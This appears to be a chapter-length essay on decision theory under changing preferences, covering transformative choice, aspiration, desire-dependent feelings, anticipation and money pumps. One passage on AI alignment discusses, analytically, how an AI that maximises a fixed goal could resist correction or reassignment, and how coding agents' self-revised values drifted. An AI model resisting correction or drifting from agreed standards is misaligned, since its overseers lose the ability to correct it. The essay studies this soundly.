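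Cognitive scientists have built a computational model of how past experience could supply the probabilities. It describes foods by taste, shape and colour and sorts them into nested categories. After simulated experience of eating green grapes and green broccoli, the model predicts that a yellow, grape-shaped object will taste like a grape and be about as enjoyable. A durian fits no familiar category, so the model can predict little about its taste, but it can add a bonus or a penalty for novelty, much like *r*. The simulation shows that such a guess can be reasonable, but not that anyone can guess well about parenthood. A long retreat is probably less familiar to the novelist than the grape-shaped object is to the model, but more familiar than the durian, because the novelist has had calm afternoons but never a calm month.

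Paul accepts that people can form probabilities about their future utilities, but she doubts that a decision based on other people's reports would be authentic. In her view, someone choosing between two familiar flavours of ice cream imagines eating each, while someone who relies on surveys of parents leaves out her own point of view and lets "Big Data or Big Morality" determine her future. Pettigrew replies that letting the majority settle a moral question is inauthentic because the majority's opinion isn't evidence of what you think right, whereas he consults parents' reports as evidence about his own utilities. This seems to answer the charge that he is borrowing other people's values, but it doesn't help with the lobotomy, where even from excellent statistics you would learn only how content you would be afterwards.

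Pettigrew discusses at length another objection, from the philosopher Sarah Moss. She holds that a degree of confidence can count as knowledge. If you know how a coin is weighted, you can know it is 60% likely to land heads. But if you are 60% confident because a usually reliable expert told you so when she was only guessing, your confidence is reasonable but isn't knowledge. Moss thinks only probabilities you know can give you a reason to act. Where the stakes are high, statistics about parents in general don't give you knowledge about yourself, because you also belong to narrower groups, such as adoptive parents or anxious people, whose figures may differ.

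On this view, the novelist may know only that the expected value of calm lies between 2 and 8. Staying is better at the bottom of that range and the retreat is better at the top. Decision theorists disagree about which options are permissible in such cases. A liberal rule permits any option that is best somewhere in the range, while a conservative rule permits only an option that is best throughout. Neither rule helps her choose, because the first permits both options and the second permits neither.

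Pettigrew answers that people can include their uncertainty about the narrower groups in the calculation. Suppose he is anxious and thinks it equally likely that anxious parents average −0.8, like parents in general, or −4. He should then use the midpoint, −2.4, which can be justified even though he hasn't ruled out either possibility. Pettigrew also points out that Moss's worry isn't specific to transformation. A doctor whose treatment cured 98% of trial patients and badly harmed the other 2% can't rule out that her patient belongs to a group that fares worse.

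Moss could treat knowledge as an ideal that we seldom reach. Pettigrew doubts that it is even the right ideal. He would be as happy with a justified belief that rain is at least 90% likely as with knowledge that it is at least 50% likely. His replies are persuasive, because if we had to know our probabilities before using them, we couldn't use them in most of the decisions where they matter.

### Opting and drifting

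Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already questioned whether decision theory applies to such choices. In the mid-1980s, she argued in *Opting* that the prevailing theory holds mainly for medium-sized decisions. *Big Decisions* compares the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. When a decision is as small as choosing between identical boxes of corn flakes, a shopper would be foolish to deliberate, so she just picks one (Oxford University Press, 2021).

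Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" for the largest decisions. A person opts when she knowingly makes an irreversible choice that will transform her, and she remains haunted by the life she turned down. Opting differs from converting, in which a person is won over to a new outlook, and from drifting, in which she makes only ordinary decisions and later realises that together they have given her a different life.

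Ullmann-Margalit doubts that opting can be rational in the usual sense. The person before the change and the person after it can each choose rationally by her own beliefs and desires, but neither set has authority over the change itself. On this view, the novelist has no rationally correct answer to look for. One could still maximise a function that combines both selves' ratings, but somebody would have to set the weights. If the present novelist sets them, the decision still depends on her old standards.

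Ullmann-Margalit's doubt applies only to questions that the standards shared by both selves leave unsettled. Two selves can disagree about novels and still agree about nearly everything else. Both the ambitious and the calm novelist would rather avoid a retreat whose leader takes her savings and ruins her health, so some ways of being transformed are clearly worse than others.

Drifting can lead the novelist to the same outcome without any large decision. A weekend away that lowers her chance of finishing the book by one percentage point reduces her expected utility by 0.1, by her present function. If the weekend is worth more than that to her, she goes. If it also makes the book matter slightly less to her, the next weekend's reduction will be slightly smaller. A careful planner would count this effect from the start, as the realistic agent does. A drifter treats each weekend as a medium-sized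 decision, and may lose her ambition without ever having asked whether to give it up.

In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) suggest that people find opting so painful because they dread closing off a life they might have led. Their example is Penelope in the *Odyssey*, who can't decide whether to wait for her husband or remarry. She has only two options, so the pain can't come from having too much to calculate. It also can't come only from trying to work out something that can't be worked out, because most people in an earlier study enjoyed imagining outlandish, life-altering choices, which doesn't close off any life.

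A machine that simply maximised expected utility would not have this reluctance, though its designers could give it a preference for keeping options open. But such a preference also rewards delay, and a novelist who gave it enough weight would neither leave for the retreat nor commit to the book.

### What people choose in experiments

Some experiments have asked people whether they would change their own preferences or beliefs. Researchers asked online volunteers to imagine choosing between petting a puppy and having a mildly painful electric shock, each for five minutes. In this scenario, the volunteers could first press a button that would alter their preferences or beliefs for those five minutes. Each version of the scenario went to a separate group of about 80 people, some of whom the researchers excluded for failing an attention check.

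| Effect of the button | Share who would press it |
|---|---|
| Petting the puppy becomes even more pleasant | 71% |
| The shock becomes more pleasant than the puppy | 48% |
| They become certain, without evidence, that the puppy is behind the left-hand door | About a third |

The researchers modelled the second result with a weighted average of present and later utilities. On average, people rated the puppy at about +70 and the shock at about −65, and the button would raise the shock to +90, 20 points above the puppy. If present feelings have weight α, the altered shock scores 90(1 − α) − 65α, which is higher than 70 when α is below about 0.13. The researchers estimated α at about 0.1. But a nearly even split could also mean that some people gave their present feelings no weight while others gave them a great deal.

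Nearly three in ten people also refused the first button, which would only have increased a pleasure they already wanted. One compared it to taking a drug. Some who refused the second button may likewise have objected to any tampering, whatever its effect.

These refusals suggested that people value keeping their current beliefs and preferences, so the researchers added a term to their model for the distance between the present self and the new one. In a further experiment, 107 people considered a device that would make them happier but less intelligent, or more intelligent but less happy. About half (54) chose no change, 30 chose happiness and 23 chose intelligence. Those willing to lose intelligence thought that losing it would make less difference to who they were. With the distance term, refusing a happier life can still count as maximising utility. However, a large enough penalty for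 distance could explain any refusal, so the term is informative only if researchers measure the distance separately, as they did here by asking for ratings. All these choices were imaginary, and the puppy experiments concerned changes lasting five minutes, so they are weak evidence about parenthood or retreats.

### Acting for a value you only partly see

Paul and Ullmann-Margalit concentrate on a single moment of choice. The philosopher Agnes Callard is more interested in how people change their values slowly and by their own efforts, a process she calls aspiration. In Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), she says she is trying to explain how people get themselves to "care about things that they don't yet care about".

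Callard's example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to value classical music more than she does. She can't be acting on a full appreciation of music, because that is what she hopes to get from the class. If she were there only for an easy grade, she would have no reason to keep listening afterwards. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) introduces the proleptic reason, which lets the student act on the value of music while knowing that she grasps it poorly. She may keep herself going with grades or small treats, but she would give these up if they stopped helping her hear more in the music.

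Callard's view challenges philosophers who think you have a reason to do something only if reasoning well from what you already want could lead you to do it. The student doesn't yet want the thing that would justify taking the class. One reply is that she already has a higher-order preference, wanting to appreciate music, and that this is enough. But she wants to appreciate music because she suspects it is worth appreciating, so the higher-order preference seems to rest on the value she can't yet see clearly.

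*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, finds the theory "more baffling than enlightening" and objects that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but don't actually want to engage in them. This is a reasonable worry about the student. Most people who take up classical music have already enjoyed some of it, and ordinary curiosity gives them a reason to listen to more. Callard's account is more useful when the early stages are dull and the person persists because she thinks her boredom is her own fault.

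Callard's account applies to the novelist's choice only if she is already an aspirant. If she has glimpsed something in calm people that she feels she is missing, she has a proleptic reason to go. But she may also feel that she has only begun to understand what a good novel can be, which gives her a proleptic reason to stay. The account explains how either path could be rational but doesn't rank them. It does suggest that several short retreats might be better than one long one, since she could check along the way whether she was learning to see something or merely ceasing to care.

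We can also restate aspiration as maximising utility under uncertainty. Suppose the tedium of the class has a utility of −2 for the student, and she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that music will turn out to be worth 10 to her. The class then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, so she should take it. But by the same method, a pill that was certain to make her love music, without tedium, would be worth 10. The calculation leaves out why an aspirant might refuse that pill, which is that she wants to find out what is good about music, and a pill could just as easily have made her love traffic noise.

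### Preferences that rest on reasons

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that a utility function is not a good model of what people value, even when nothing is about to transform them. It criticises four assumptions in research on making AI systems act on human values: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI should satisfy its user's preferences, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

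Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour often assume that a person chooses option *c* with probability proportional to exp(β × EU(*c*)). The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If staying at work is worth 6 to the novelist and the retreat is worth 3, she stays about 95% of the time when β is 1 and about 57% of the time when β is 0.1. When β is 0, she chooses at random.

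Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this formula treats human errors as noise, when they are systematic. A program could try to learn people's biases along with their preferences, but behaviour alone can't even rule out that a person is trying to frustrate her own preferences. The formula also assumes that all her options can be ranked on one scale. She might have no common measure for a book and a calm mind, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

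They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. McCoy and Ullman describe an experiment that supports at least the claim that preferences are constructed. Experimenters asked one group whether they would pay $10 to hear a professor read poetry, and another whether they would attend if someone paid them $10. The first group later had a higher opinion of the reading. Apparently the participants had no settled opinion beforehand. If so, some of the novelist's numbers may not exist until she deliberates, and the retreat is then an extreme case of an everyday process.

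Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacement models that account for limited thinking time, use several scales or intervals instead of a single number, and represent the reasons behind a preference. With separate scales for the book and calm, staying gives the novelist a 0.6 chance of the book and no calm, and the retreat gives her a 0.1 chance and calm. Neither option is better on both scales, so they can't be ranked this way. We could rank them by adding the scales together, but that requires an exchange rate between the book and calm, which she may not have.

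A system that tries to match its user's preferences has no clear target once those preferences change or conflict, so they also propose that AI follow standards suited to its social role. The people it affects would negotiate and agree on these standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. A novelist who asked such an assistant about the retreat might expect it to explain what is likely to happen to her ambition, and not to nudge her towards whichever self would be easier to please. This standard guides how the assistant helps her but does not settle her choice.

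The criticism also applies to the view that any sufficiently intelligent agent will have a fixed top-level goal and protect it. The theorem on realistic agents assumes an agent that already maximises one function over its whole future, and shows that such an agent will in effect keep that function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that an agent must be like this to be intelligent or rational. They describe tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't fit together into a single utility function. Such a system might reliably prefer a clear draft of a letter to a muddled one, but have no preference about whether its next task is a letter or a game of chess. It would have no overall goal to protect when its user gives it different work.

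A defender of fixed goals can reply that every policy is optimal for some utility function, as Everitt and colleagues noted. This is true, but a function chosen to fit the behaviour afterwards does not predict what the agent will do next. If designers instead gave the system the final goal of being a good assistant, it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to assign it another role. Restating the role as a goal to maximise can therefore bring back the resistance to correction that the role was meant to avoid.

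Standards written in words can also drift, as they did when Liang and colleagues let coding agents revise their own statements of values. An agent without a fixed goal may be easier to correct, but may have less reason to keep the standards people agreed on. The people who write these standards therefore have to decide who may change them.

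## Whether an agent can maximise its own feelings

An agent can have one settled utility function and still be unable to work out an expected utility. This happens when she values feelings of her own that depend on how much she wants the things that cause them. To decide how much to want something, she needs to know how much she would enjoy it, but her enjoyment depends on how much she wants it.

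Kusser and Spohn argue in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory* (1992) that such cases are very common and that expected utility theory fails in them. They present the problem as a modern form of an argument by the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, who held that people find happiness in getting things they already want. Someone who wanted only to be happy would therefore have nothing to pursue, except perhaps the avoidance of pain.

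### How a want can affect its own value

Kusser and Spohn describe deliberation as working backwards. An agent starts from the things she wants for their own sake, asks what would cause them, and passes their value back along the chain until she reaches her own acts. Let I(A) be the value of an event A for its own sake and U(A) its total utility. If A may lead to B, then

U(A) = I(A) + P(B | A) × U(B) + P(not B | A) × U(not B)

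One of their examples is choosing a profession, shown here with invented numbers. Nadia could become a teacher or keep her office job, which is worth 5 to her. She places no value on teaching for its own sake, so I(A) is 0. Being happy in her work is worth 10 and being unhappy is worth 0. If she has a 0.6 chance of being happy as a teacher, teaching is worth 6, so she should change jobs.

But her chance of happiness may depend on how much she wants to teach. A noisy class might delight someone who had longed for the job and exhaust someone who drifted into it. In that case, her chance of happiness varies with the strength of her desire, so she can't use a single figure of 0.6 to calculate that strength.

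Most desires don't cause this problem. How much you want to stay dry affects whether you take an umbrella, but once you are holding it, wanting to stay dry even more won't keep off any more rain. The act "screens off" the desire, which means that once we know the act, the desire makes no further difference to the probability of the result. Kusser and Spohn argue that decision theory tacitly assumes this. The assumption fails for Nadia because her desire affects both which job she takes and how she feels in that job.

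### Why the problem is common

Feelings often depend on prior wants. In one of Kusser and Spohn's examples, two men watch the same touchdown, and one exults while the other gets nervous, because they support different teams. In another, a woman is miserable to find herself pregnant but very happy to be pregnant again two years later, because this time she wanted a baby. Relief and disappointment also depend on prior wants, since nobody feels relieved to escape something she didn't mind.

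The problem can arise not only for hedonists but for anyone who values some feelings for their own sake, even if she values many other things too.

Some of these feelings seem to depend only on what people want for its own sake, which is settled before any calculation starts. Many football supporters, for example, seem to want their team to win, and not merely to enjoy its winning, so they can predict their exultation from a desire they already have. One might object that all these feelings work this way. Kusser and Spohn reply that the pregnant woman's happiness depends on her whole desire for a baby, which includes her wish to please her husband and her hope of the happiness a baby will bring. Nadia's case is clearer, because she wants to teach only if teaching will make her happy. The circle therefore requires a desire that rests at least partly on the expected feeling, so it is somewhat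 less common than the football example suggests.

Another objection is that the idea is incoherent, since a person can't both enjoy something because she wants it and want it because she enjoys it. Kusser and Spohn answer that "because" has two meanings here. Wanting the thing is one cause of her enjoyment, and the prospect of enjoyment is one of her reasons for wanting it.

### Looking for a want that fits

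Kusser and Spohn say they have no solution, but they do sketch a condition that any solution must meet. If Nadia wants to teach with strength *x*, then teaching, given that she wants it that much, must also be worth *x*:

*x* = 10 × P(happy | she teaches and wants to with strength *x*)

Depending on how her wants affect her feelings, this equation may have one answer, several or none.

| Effect of wanting to teach | Chance of happiness | Values that fit |
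|---|---|---|
| Helps steadily | 0.2 + 0.05*x* | 4 |
| Helps once it is strong | 0.2 if *x* is below 5, otherwise 0.8 | 2 and 8 |
| Gets in the way | 0.8 if *x* is below 5, otherwise 0.2 | None |

If Nadia's chance of being happy as a teacher rises steadily with her desire to teach, she can solve the problem. Suppose she starts with a desire of strength 8. Her chance of happiness is then 0.6, so teaching is worth 6. If she lowers her desire to 6, teaching is worth 5. Further corrections bring her desire towards 4, so she should keep the office job.

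If wanting to teach helps her enjoy the job only once the desire is strong, there are two answers to whether she should take it. If she wants to teach with strength 8, she should take the job, and she can expect to be happy in it. If she wants it with strength 2, she should refuse, and she is right that she would probably have been unhappy. The facts about teaching and the value she puts on happiness are the same in both cases, so they can't determine what she should do.

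She might try to average over her possible desires. If she thinks strengths of 2 and 8 are equally likely, her chance of happiness is 0.5 and teaching is worth 5. But she now knows that her desire to teach has strength 5, which gives her a 0.8 chance of happiness and makes teaching worth 8. Kusser and Spohn call this self-defeating, because the calculation removes the uncertainty it started from.

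If wanting to teach makes Nadia less likely to be happy teaching, no strength of desire matches what teaching is worth to her. When she barely wants to teach, teaching is worth 8, which gives her a reason to want it that much. But once she does, it is worth only 2. This mismatch depends on the sudden drop at 5. If her chance of happiness fell smoothly as her desire grew, some strength of desire would match.

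The novelist may face the smooth version, since striving for calm can prevent it. Suppose calm is worth 8 to her instead of 2, and her chance of becoming calm on the retreat is 1 − 0.1*x*, where *x* is how much she wants to go. The retreat also leaves her a 0.1 chance of finishing a book worth 10, so *x* = 1 + 8(1 − 0.1*x*), which gives *x* = 5. The retreat is therefore worth 5 and staying at work is worth 6, so she should stay. If she could go without caring whether she went, she would be certain to become calm, and the retreat would be worth 9.

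Broome (1994), in *The mutual determination of wants and benefits*, replied that decision theory can easily handle wants and benefits that determine each other. This seems right when exactly one value fits, because the agent only has to solve an equation. It is harder to accept when two values fit and each would lead to a different job. The theory can still rule out a desire of strength 5, but Nadia needs a further reason to settle on 2 or 8.

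Another obvious reason is that 8 promises more happiness. Kusser and Spohn doubt that people could use this rule. Few people know how satisfying free climbing would be if they wanted to be free climbers, and few can take up a desire just because it would make them happier. They suggest that the equation is more useful as a standard for learning. When the thrill of rock and roll fades, a fan's desire for it no longer matches the pleasure she gets, and she has to find new desires or learn to enjoy the music in another way, though the equation doesn't determine which.

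People do seem able to choose by predicted feelings in simpler cases. The chapter *Pleasure, Utility, and Choice* reports several experiments consistent with people weighing predicted pleasure against predicted pain and choosing the option with more expected pleasure. These results don't refute Kusser and Spohn, because people can do this without difficulty when their wants have little effect on the feeling, or when they already know how much they want each option.

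### Describing outcomes more finely

A natural reply is that "becoming a teacher" describes the outcome too coarsely. If Nadia cares about her feelings, the description should include them.

Decision theorists often use this method to deal with regret. Many people prefer £2,400 for certain to a gamble that offers slightly more but carries a small risk of nothing. The same people often take the larger prize when both options will probably pay nothing. This pattern, known as the Allais preference, violates the independence condition if outcomes are only sums of money. *Counterfactual Desirability* describes a common way to make sense of it, which is to count regret as part of the outcome. Getting nothing after turning down a certain £2,400 is then a worse outcome than getting nothing when nothing was likely anyway.

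The method works for regret of this kind because the gambler's choice, her alternatives and the result together determine how much regret she feels. It doesn't solve Nadia's problem. Even if we describe one outcome as "teaching happily after wanting to teach with strength 8" and give it a fixed utility of 10, its probability still depends on how much she wants to teach. Kusser and Spohn point out that the difficulty lies in the probabilities and would remain even if the utilities took every combination of event and feeling into account.

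We can also make the desire part of the option. An agent that can edit her own wants could then compare "want to teach with strength 8, and teach", worth 8, with "want to teach with strength 2, and teach", worth 2, and with staying in the office, worth 5. Each plan has a definite value because she judges them all by the value she puts on happiness, which doesn't change. The theorems about realistic agents don't cover her, since they apply only when utilities ignore self-modification, but under the present-goal rule she should still pick the best plan.

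When wanting to teach reduces the happiness she gets from it, her best plan is to teach while hardly wanting to, which is worth 8. This plan may be hard to carry out. If she keeps adjusting her wants to match the happiness she expects, she will soon want to teach and spoil the result, so she would also have to stop herself from making that adjustment.

The toxin puzzle has a similar structure. Someone offers you a fortune if tonight you intend to drink a mildly unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. The reward depends on your state of mind, and tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how you could form the intention. Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* defends drinking with "reflexive" decision models, which represent the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions as causes of what she does. A model of Nadia's choice would likewise need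 to include her desires as causes.

### Feelings that depend on expectations

Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which feelings depend on what people expect. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends expected utility theory to people who feel emotions such as hope or dread before they learn what will happen. Its model adds the value of these feelings to the value of the later outcome, so an agent can work out what she will choose later, and then what she should expect now.

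This order of reasoning fails if her expectations also affect what she will later prefer. Her later choice then depends on her expectation, which is correct only if it matches that choice, so she can't work out either one first. Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, therefore looks for a "personal equilibrium", in which an agent expects to do something and, given that expectation, does best by doing it. This is like looking for a desire that fits, but with an expectation instead.

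Suppose a shopper who expected to buy some shoes gets utility 3 from buying them and 2 from leaving them, because she would feel their absence as a loss. If she expected not to buy them, she gets 0 from buying, because she would feel the price as a loss, and 1 from leaving them. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. Buying as expected is better than not buying as expected, but a shopper who already expects not to buy would get 0, not 3, if she changed her mind in the shop.

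In another of Kőszegi's examples, a woman is going to a restaurant and can eat a light meal or a rich one.

| | Eats light | Eats rich |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to eat light | 2 | 3 |
| Expected to eat rich | 0 | 1 |

The best plan she could correctly foresee is to expect a light meal and eat one, which gives her a payoff of 2. But if she expected a light meal, she would do better by ordering the rich one. She can predict this, so she expects the rich meal, eats it and gets 1. Like Ulysses, she would gain by binding herself in advance, for example by booking a restaurant that serves only light food, even though her ranking never changes.

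She would do better still, scoring 3, if she could wrongly expect a light meal and then eat a rich one. Kőszegi notes that an agent who enjoys anticipation may therefore prefer not to be rational. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models people whose beliefs best balance the pleasure of optimism against the harm from the bad decisions it causes. A little optimism usually helps, because a small error in a good decision does very little harm. As an invented example, suppose a bias of size *b* adds *b* to the pleasure of looking forward and worsens results by 2*b*². The best bias is then 0.25, which adds 0.25 and subtracts 0.125. An agent who could edit her own beliefs would have a reason to give herself this bias, without any change in her goals.

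Disappointment can also make news valuable even when nobody can act on it. Kőszegi describes an employee who will receive a bonus of either $10,000 or $20,000, with equal probability. Suppose that getting $10,000 after firmly expecting $20,000 would lower her utility by 30 through disappointment, and that getting $20,000 after firmly expecting $10,000 would raise it by 6 through pleasant surprise. Suppose also that both effects are halved if she thinks the two bonuses equally likely. Waiting then lowers her utility by ½ × 15 − ½ × 3 = 6 on average, so she should find out now, if we ignore any disappointment at the news itself.

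But partial news can be worse than none. In Kőszegi's figures, someone equally likely to get the best, the middling or the worst of three outcomes loses 3 on average by staying ignorant. If she learns only whether she will get the middling one, she loses 4, because two times out of three she still has to wait to hear whether she will get the best or the worst. Someone who cared only about the outcomes would be indifferent to such news.

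People's feelings may also depend on their beliefs about one another. In *Dynamic psychological games* (2009), Battigalli and Dufwenberg study people who care about emotions, other people's intentions or what others think of them. For example, a guest may feel guilty about leaving early only if she thinks her host expected her to stay. Their paper builds on 1989 work by John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, who argued that traditional game theory was poorly suited to such motives.

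### Wanting not to maximise

An agent might also care about whether she chooses rationally. In *A desire that thwarts decision theory* (2019), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes an agent who wants not to maximise expected utility. This is a desire about how she chooses, not a higher-order preference. If it is her only basic desire and she knows her own desires perfectly, then arguably all her options always have the same expected utility, so any choice maximises it and she can never get what she wants.

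A worse problem appears if she also likes apples. Suppose she must choose between an apple, worth 1 unit of utility to her, and a banana, worth 0, and that she loses 2 units if she chooses an option that maximises expected utility.

| Supposition | Value of apple | Value of banana | Option with higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the apple maximises | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | Banana |
| Only the banana maximises | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | Apple |
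| Both maximise | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | Apple |

Every supposition leads to a contradiction, so Schwarz concludes that at least one of the agent's options has no well-defined expected utility. No assignment of values fits, as with Nadia when wanting gets in the way. Weakening the desire doesn't always solve the problem. If the penalty for maximising were only 0.5, the agent could consistently choose the apple over the banana, but the contradiction would return if she had to choose between that apple and a pear worth 0.8.

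The opposite desire causes a different problem. Suppose maximising expected utility is worth an extra 2 to her. If we assume that only the apple maximises, the apple is worth 3 and the banana 0, so the assumption holds. But if we assume that only the banana maximises, the banana is worth 2 and the apple 1, so that assumption holds too. A strong enough love of being rational would therefore allow her to choose the fruit she likes less and be right that her choice maximised expected utility.

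These desires cause trouble because they are about the result of the calculation that uses them. An agent's wish to choose on impulse, or to surprise someone who thinks she is predictable, does not cause this problem. Whether she acts on impulse is an ordinary fact about her, so she can assign it a utility without first working out which option is best.

### Which agents the standard theory still covers

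Standard theory works for agents who care only about the world outside their minds, such as a paperclip maximiser or a father who wants his daughter to be healthy after his death, because their wants affect that world only through what they do. It also works for many people who care about their feelings. Kusser and Spohn mention a diner who tries an exotic dish, doesn't like it and lowers her estimate of how much she would enjoy it again. If wanting the dish doesn't change how it tastes to her, she has only learned a fact.

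Kőszegi proves that some agents whose feelings depend on their expectations still behave like standard agents, in that everything they do fits some utility function defined over outcomes alone. Under a mild technical assumption, this is true of an agent who is indifferent between any two choices that her expectations could make self-fulfilling, whose later choices never conflict with her earlier plans, and who doesn't care how soon she hears news that she can't act on. The result covers only behaviour, so she may still have a happier or more anxious life than another agent who makes the same choices.

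The restaurant-goer fails the condition about plans. If she could edit her wants, she might give herself a lasting dislike of rich food. She could then expect to eat light and actually do so. By her present ratings this would be worth 2 instead of 1, so she would have a reason to change her tastes even though she began with a single, stable utility function.

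## Whether changing preferences make an agent exploitable

The restaurant-goer would gain by changing her tastes because she can't otherwise keep to the plan she likes best. Many decision theorists think conflicting preferences carry a worse danger, that other people can use them to take the agent's money. According to coherence arguments, someone can offer an agent without a consistent utility function a series of choices in which it picks what it prefers each time and ends up with a loss it could certainly have avoided. If this also applies to preferences that conflict over time, an agent has a reason to keep its goals fixed, whatever they are.

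### A money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate negotiating with a corrupt dean in 1955. The dean has offered her a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, because it has more prestige for only slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. Her preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

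The dean lets her swap contracts for a bribe of $20 each time. She pays to move from the full professorship to the assistant post, then to the associate post, and back to the full professorship. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the process.

She could escape this pump by looking ahead, but Gustafsson describes another that works on people who do. Suppose the dean announces all his offers in advance. She can pay $20 now to settle on the full professorship. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. If she refuses everything, she keeps the full professorship for free. She knows that she would accept the assistant post at the end, so she would accept the associate post to avoid ending up with the assistant one. Refusing to pay now would therefore leave her with the associate post. She prefers the full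 professorship even at a cost of $20, so she pays for a contract that she could have kept for free.

Gustafsson holds the candidate's preferences fixed throughout, and he sees nothing irrational in revising one's preferences. But a similar trick works on someone whose preferences are consistent at every moment but change over time. In Pettigrew's example, a friend has spare tickets for two musicals, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton*, and you pay (say) £5 for that ticket although you could have the other for free. By the afternoon you prefer *In the Heights*, and you pay another £5 to swap. You have then paid £10 for a ticket you could have had for free.

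### Whose loss it is

You have wasted £10 and have a ticket that is right by your afternoon ranking but wrong by your morning one. By either ranking, a free ticket to *In the Heights* would have been better. Yet each trade was good by the preferences you had when you made it. Two people who share a car could waste money in the same way if each kept repainting it their own favourite colour.

The economist Robert Strotz made this comparison with separate people in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), writing that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared a person to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the yearly income from an estate. Each year the oldest dies and the next brother takes over, with different views about how to share the money. Strotz doubted that there was any answer to what the family wants beyond what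 each brother wants.

The philosopher Brian Hedden has used a similar idea to defend agents who fall into money pumps. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two people each do what is best by their own preferences, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Most theorists don't conclude that either player was irrational. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma requires players who want different things, whereas his job candidate wants the same things at every stage. This is a good defence of his own pumps, but it doesn't apply to the theatre tickets, because your morning and afternoon selves want different things.

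The comparison with other people is imperfect, though, because your morning self chooses first and may be able to predict what your afternoon self will do. If you know in the morning that you will swap, you can take the free ticket and save £10. You lose the money only if you fail to account for the change.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as one in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly, although each choice seems to serve them well. A simple example is the choice between taking C now and waiting to choose between A and B, when you know that waiting will reverse your ranking. With invented utilities, the decision tree is:

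```
NOW: A is worth 10, C is worth 6, B is worth 0
 |
 |-- take C -----------------------------> C
 |
 |-- wait
      |
      LATER: B is worth 10, C is worth 6, A is worth 0
      |
      |-- choose A ----------------------> A
      |
      |-- choose B ----------------------> B
```

Theorists have described three ways to choose in such a tree, and each leads to a different outcome.

| Way of choosing | Plan made now | Later choice | Outcome |
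|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Wait, then choose A | Abandons the plan | B |
| Sophisticated | Take C | None | C |
| Resolute | Wait, then choose A | Keeps to the plan | A |

A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. She waits, intending to choose A, but when the time comes she prefers B, so she takes the outcome she originally ranked last. Strotz found the same pattern in people planning their spending over time. Unless they discount the future at a constant rate, they will generally want to revise their plans as time passes. Those who don't notice this typically become what he called "spendthrifts".

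A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last choice. She sees that if she waits she will choose B, so her options are effectively B and C, and she takes C. Strotz called this "consistent planning", which means finding the best plan among those you will actually follow. It also works when the change is uncertain. If the probability of a reversal is *p*, waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*), so she should take C whenever *p* is above 0.4.

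A naive chooser predicts her later actions as the formal model's ignorant agent does, and a sophisticated chooser predicts them as its realistic agent does.

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* works through a well-known 1976 example from the economist Peter Hammond for each kind of chooser. Someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him, next best never to start, and least of all to become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer addiction to stopping. If he is naive he becomes an addict, and if he is sophisticated he never starts. Hammond's decision tree has the same shape as yours, and the cause of the reversal doesn't matter.

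The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the third approach in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute chooser waits, resolves to choose A, and does so even though she ranks A last by then. Hammond's drug user, if resolute, would try the drug and then stop. Both get what they most wanted at the start, which naive and sophisticated choosers can't.

McClennen described resolute choice as a "cooperative arrangement" between a person's present and future selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes this description but treats it as a fundamental problem whether people are psychologically capable of such choices. A further difficulty is that people usually cooperate because each of them gains, but in the case of A, B and C only your earlier self gains from resolute choice. Your later self would get A, which she ranks last, whereas if you had been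 sophisticated she would have got C, which she ranks second.

Resolve makes more sense against a passing temptation. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone who plans to watch one episode of a television show during a coffee break and then wants to watch another. She seems to do better by her own standards if she stops after one, and by the evening she will presumably agree. In the case of A, B and C, you never go back to ranking A first, so you won't later be glad that you kept to the plan.

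Gustafsson rejects resolute choice. He holds that whether an option is rational depends only on what you can still reach, not on branches of the decision tree you have already passed. Once C is no longer available, someone who prefers B to A should therefore choose B.

### Binding yourself in advance

If you could make B unavailable, you could wait and get A without needing any resolve. Strotz called this strategy precommitment, and his paper opens with Ulysses ordering his men to tie him up. He observed that people often pay for precommitment, for example by saving through insurance policies and Christmas clubs that offer poor returns. He himself took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

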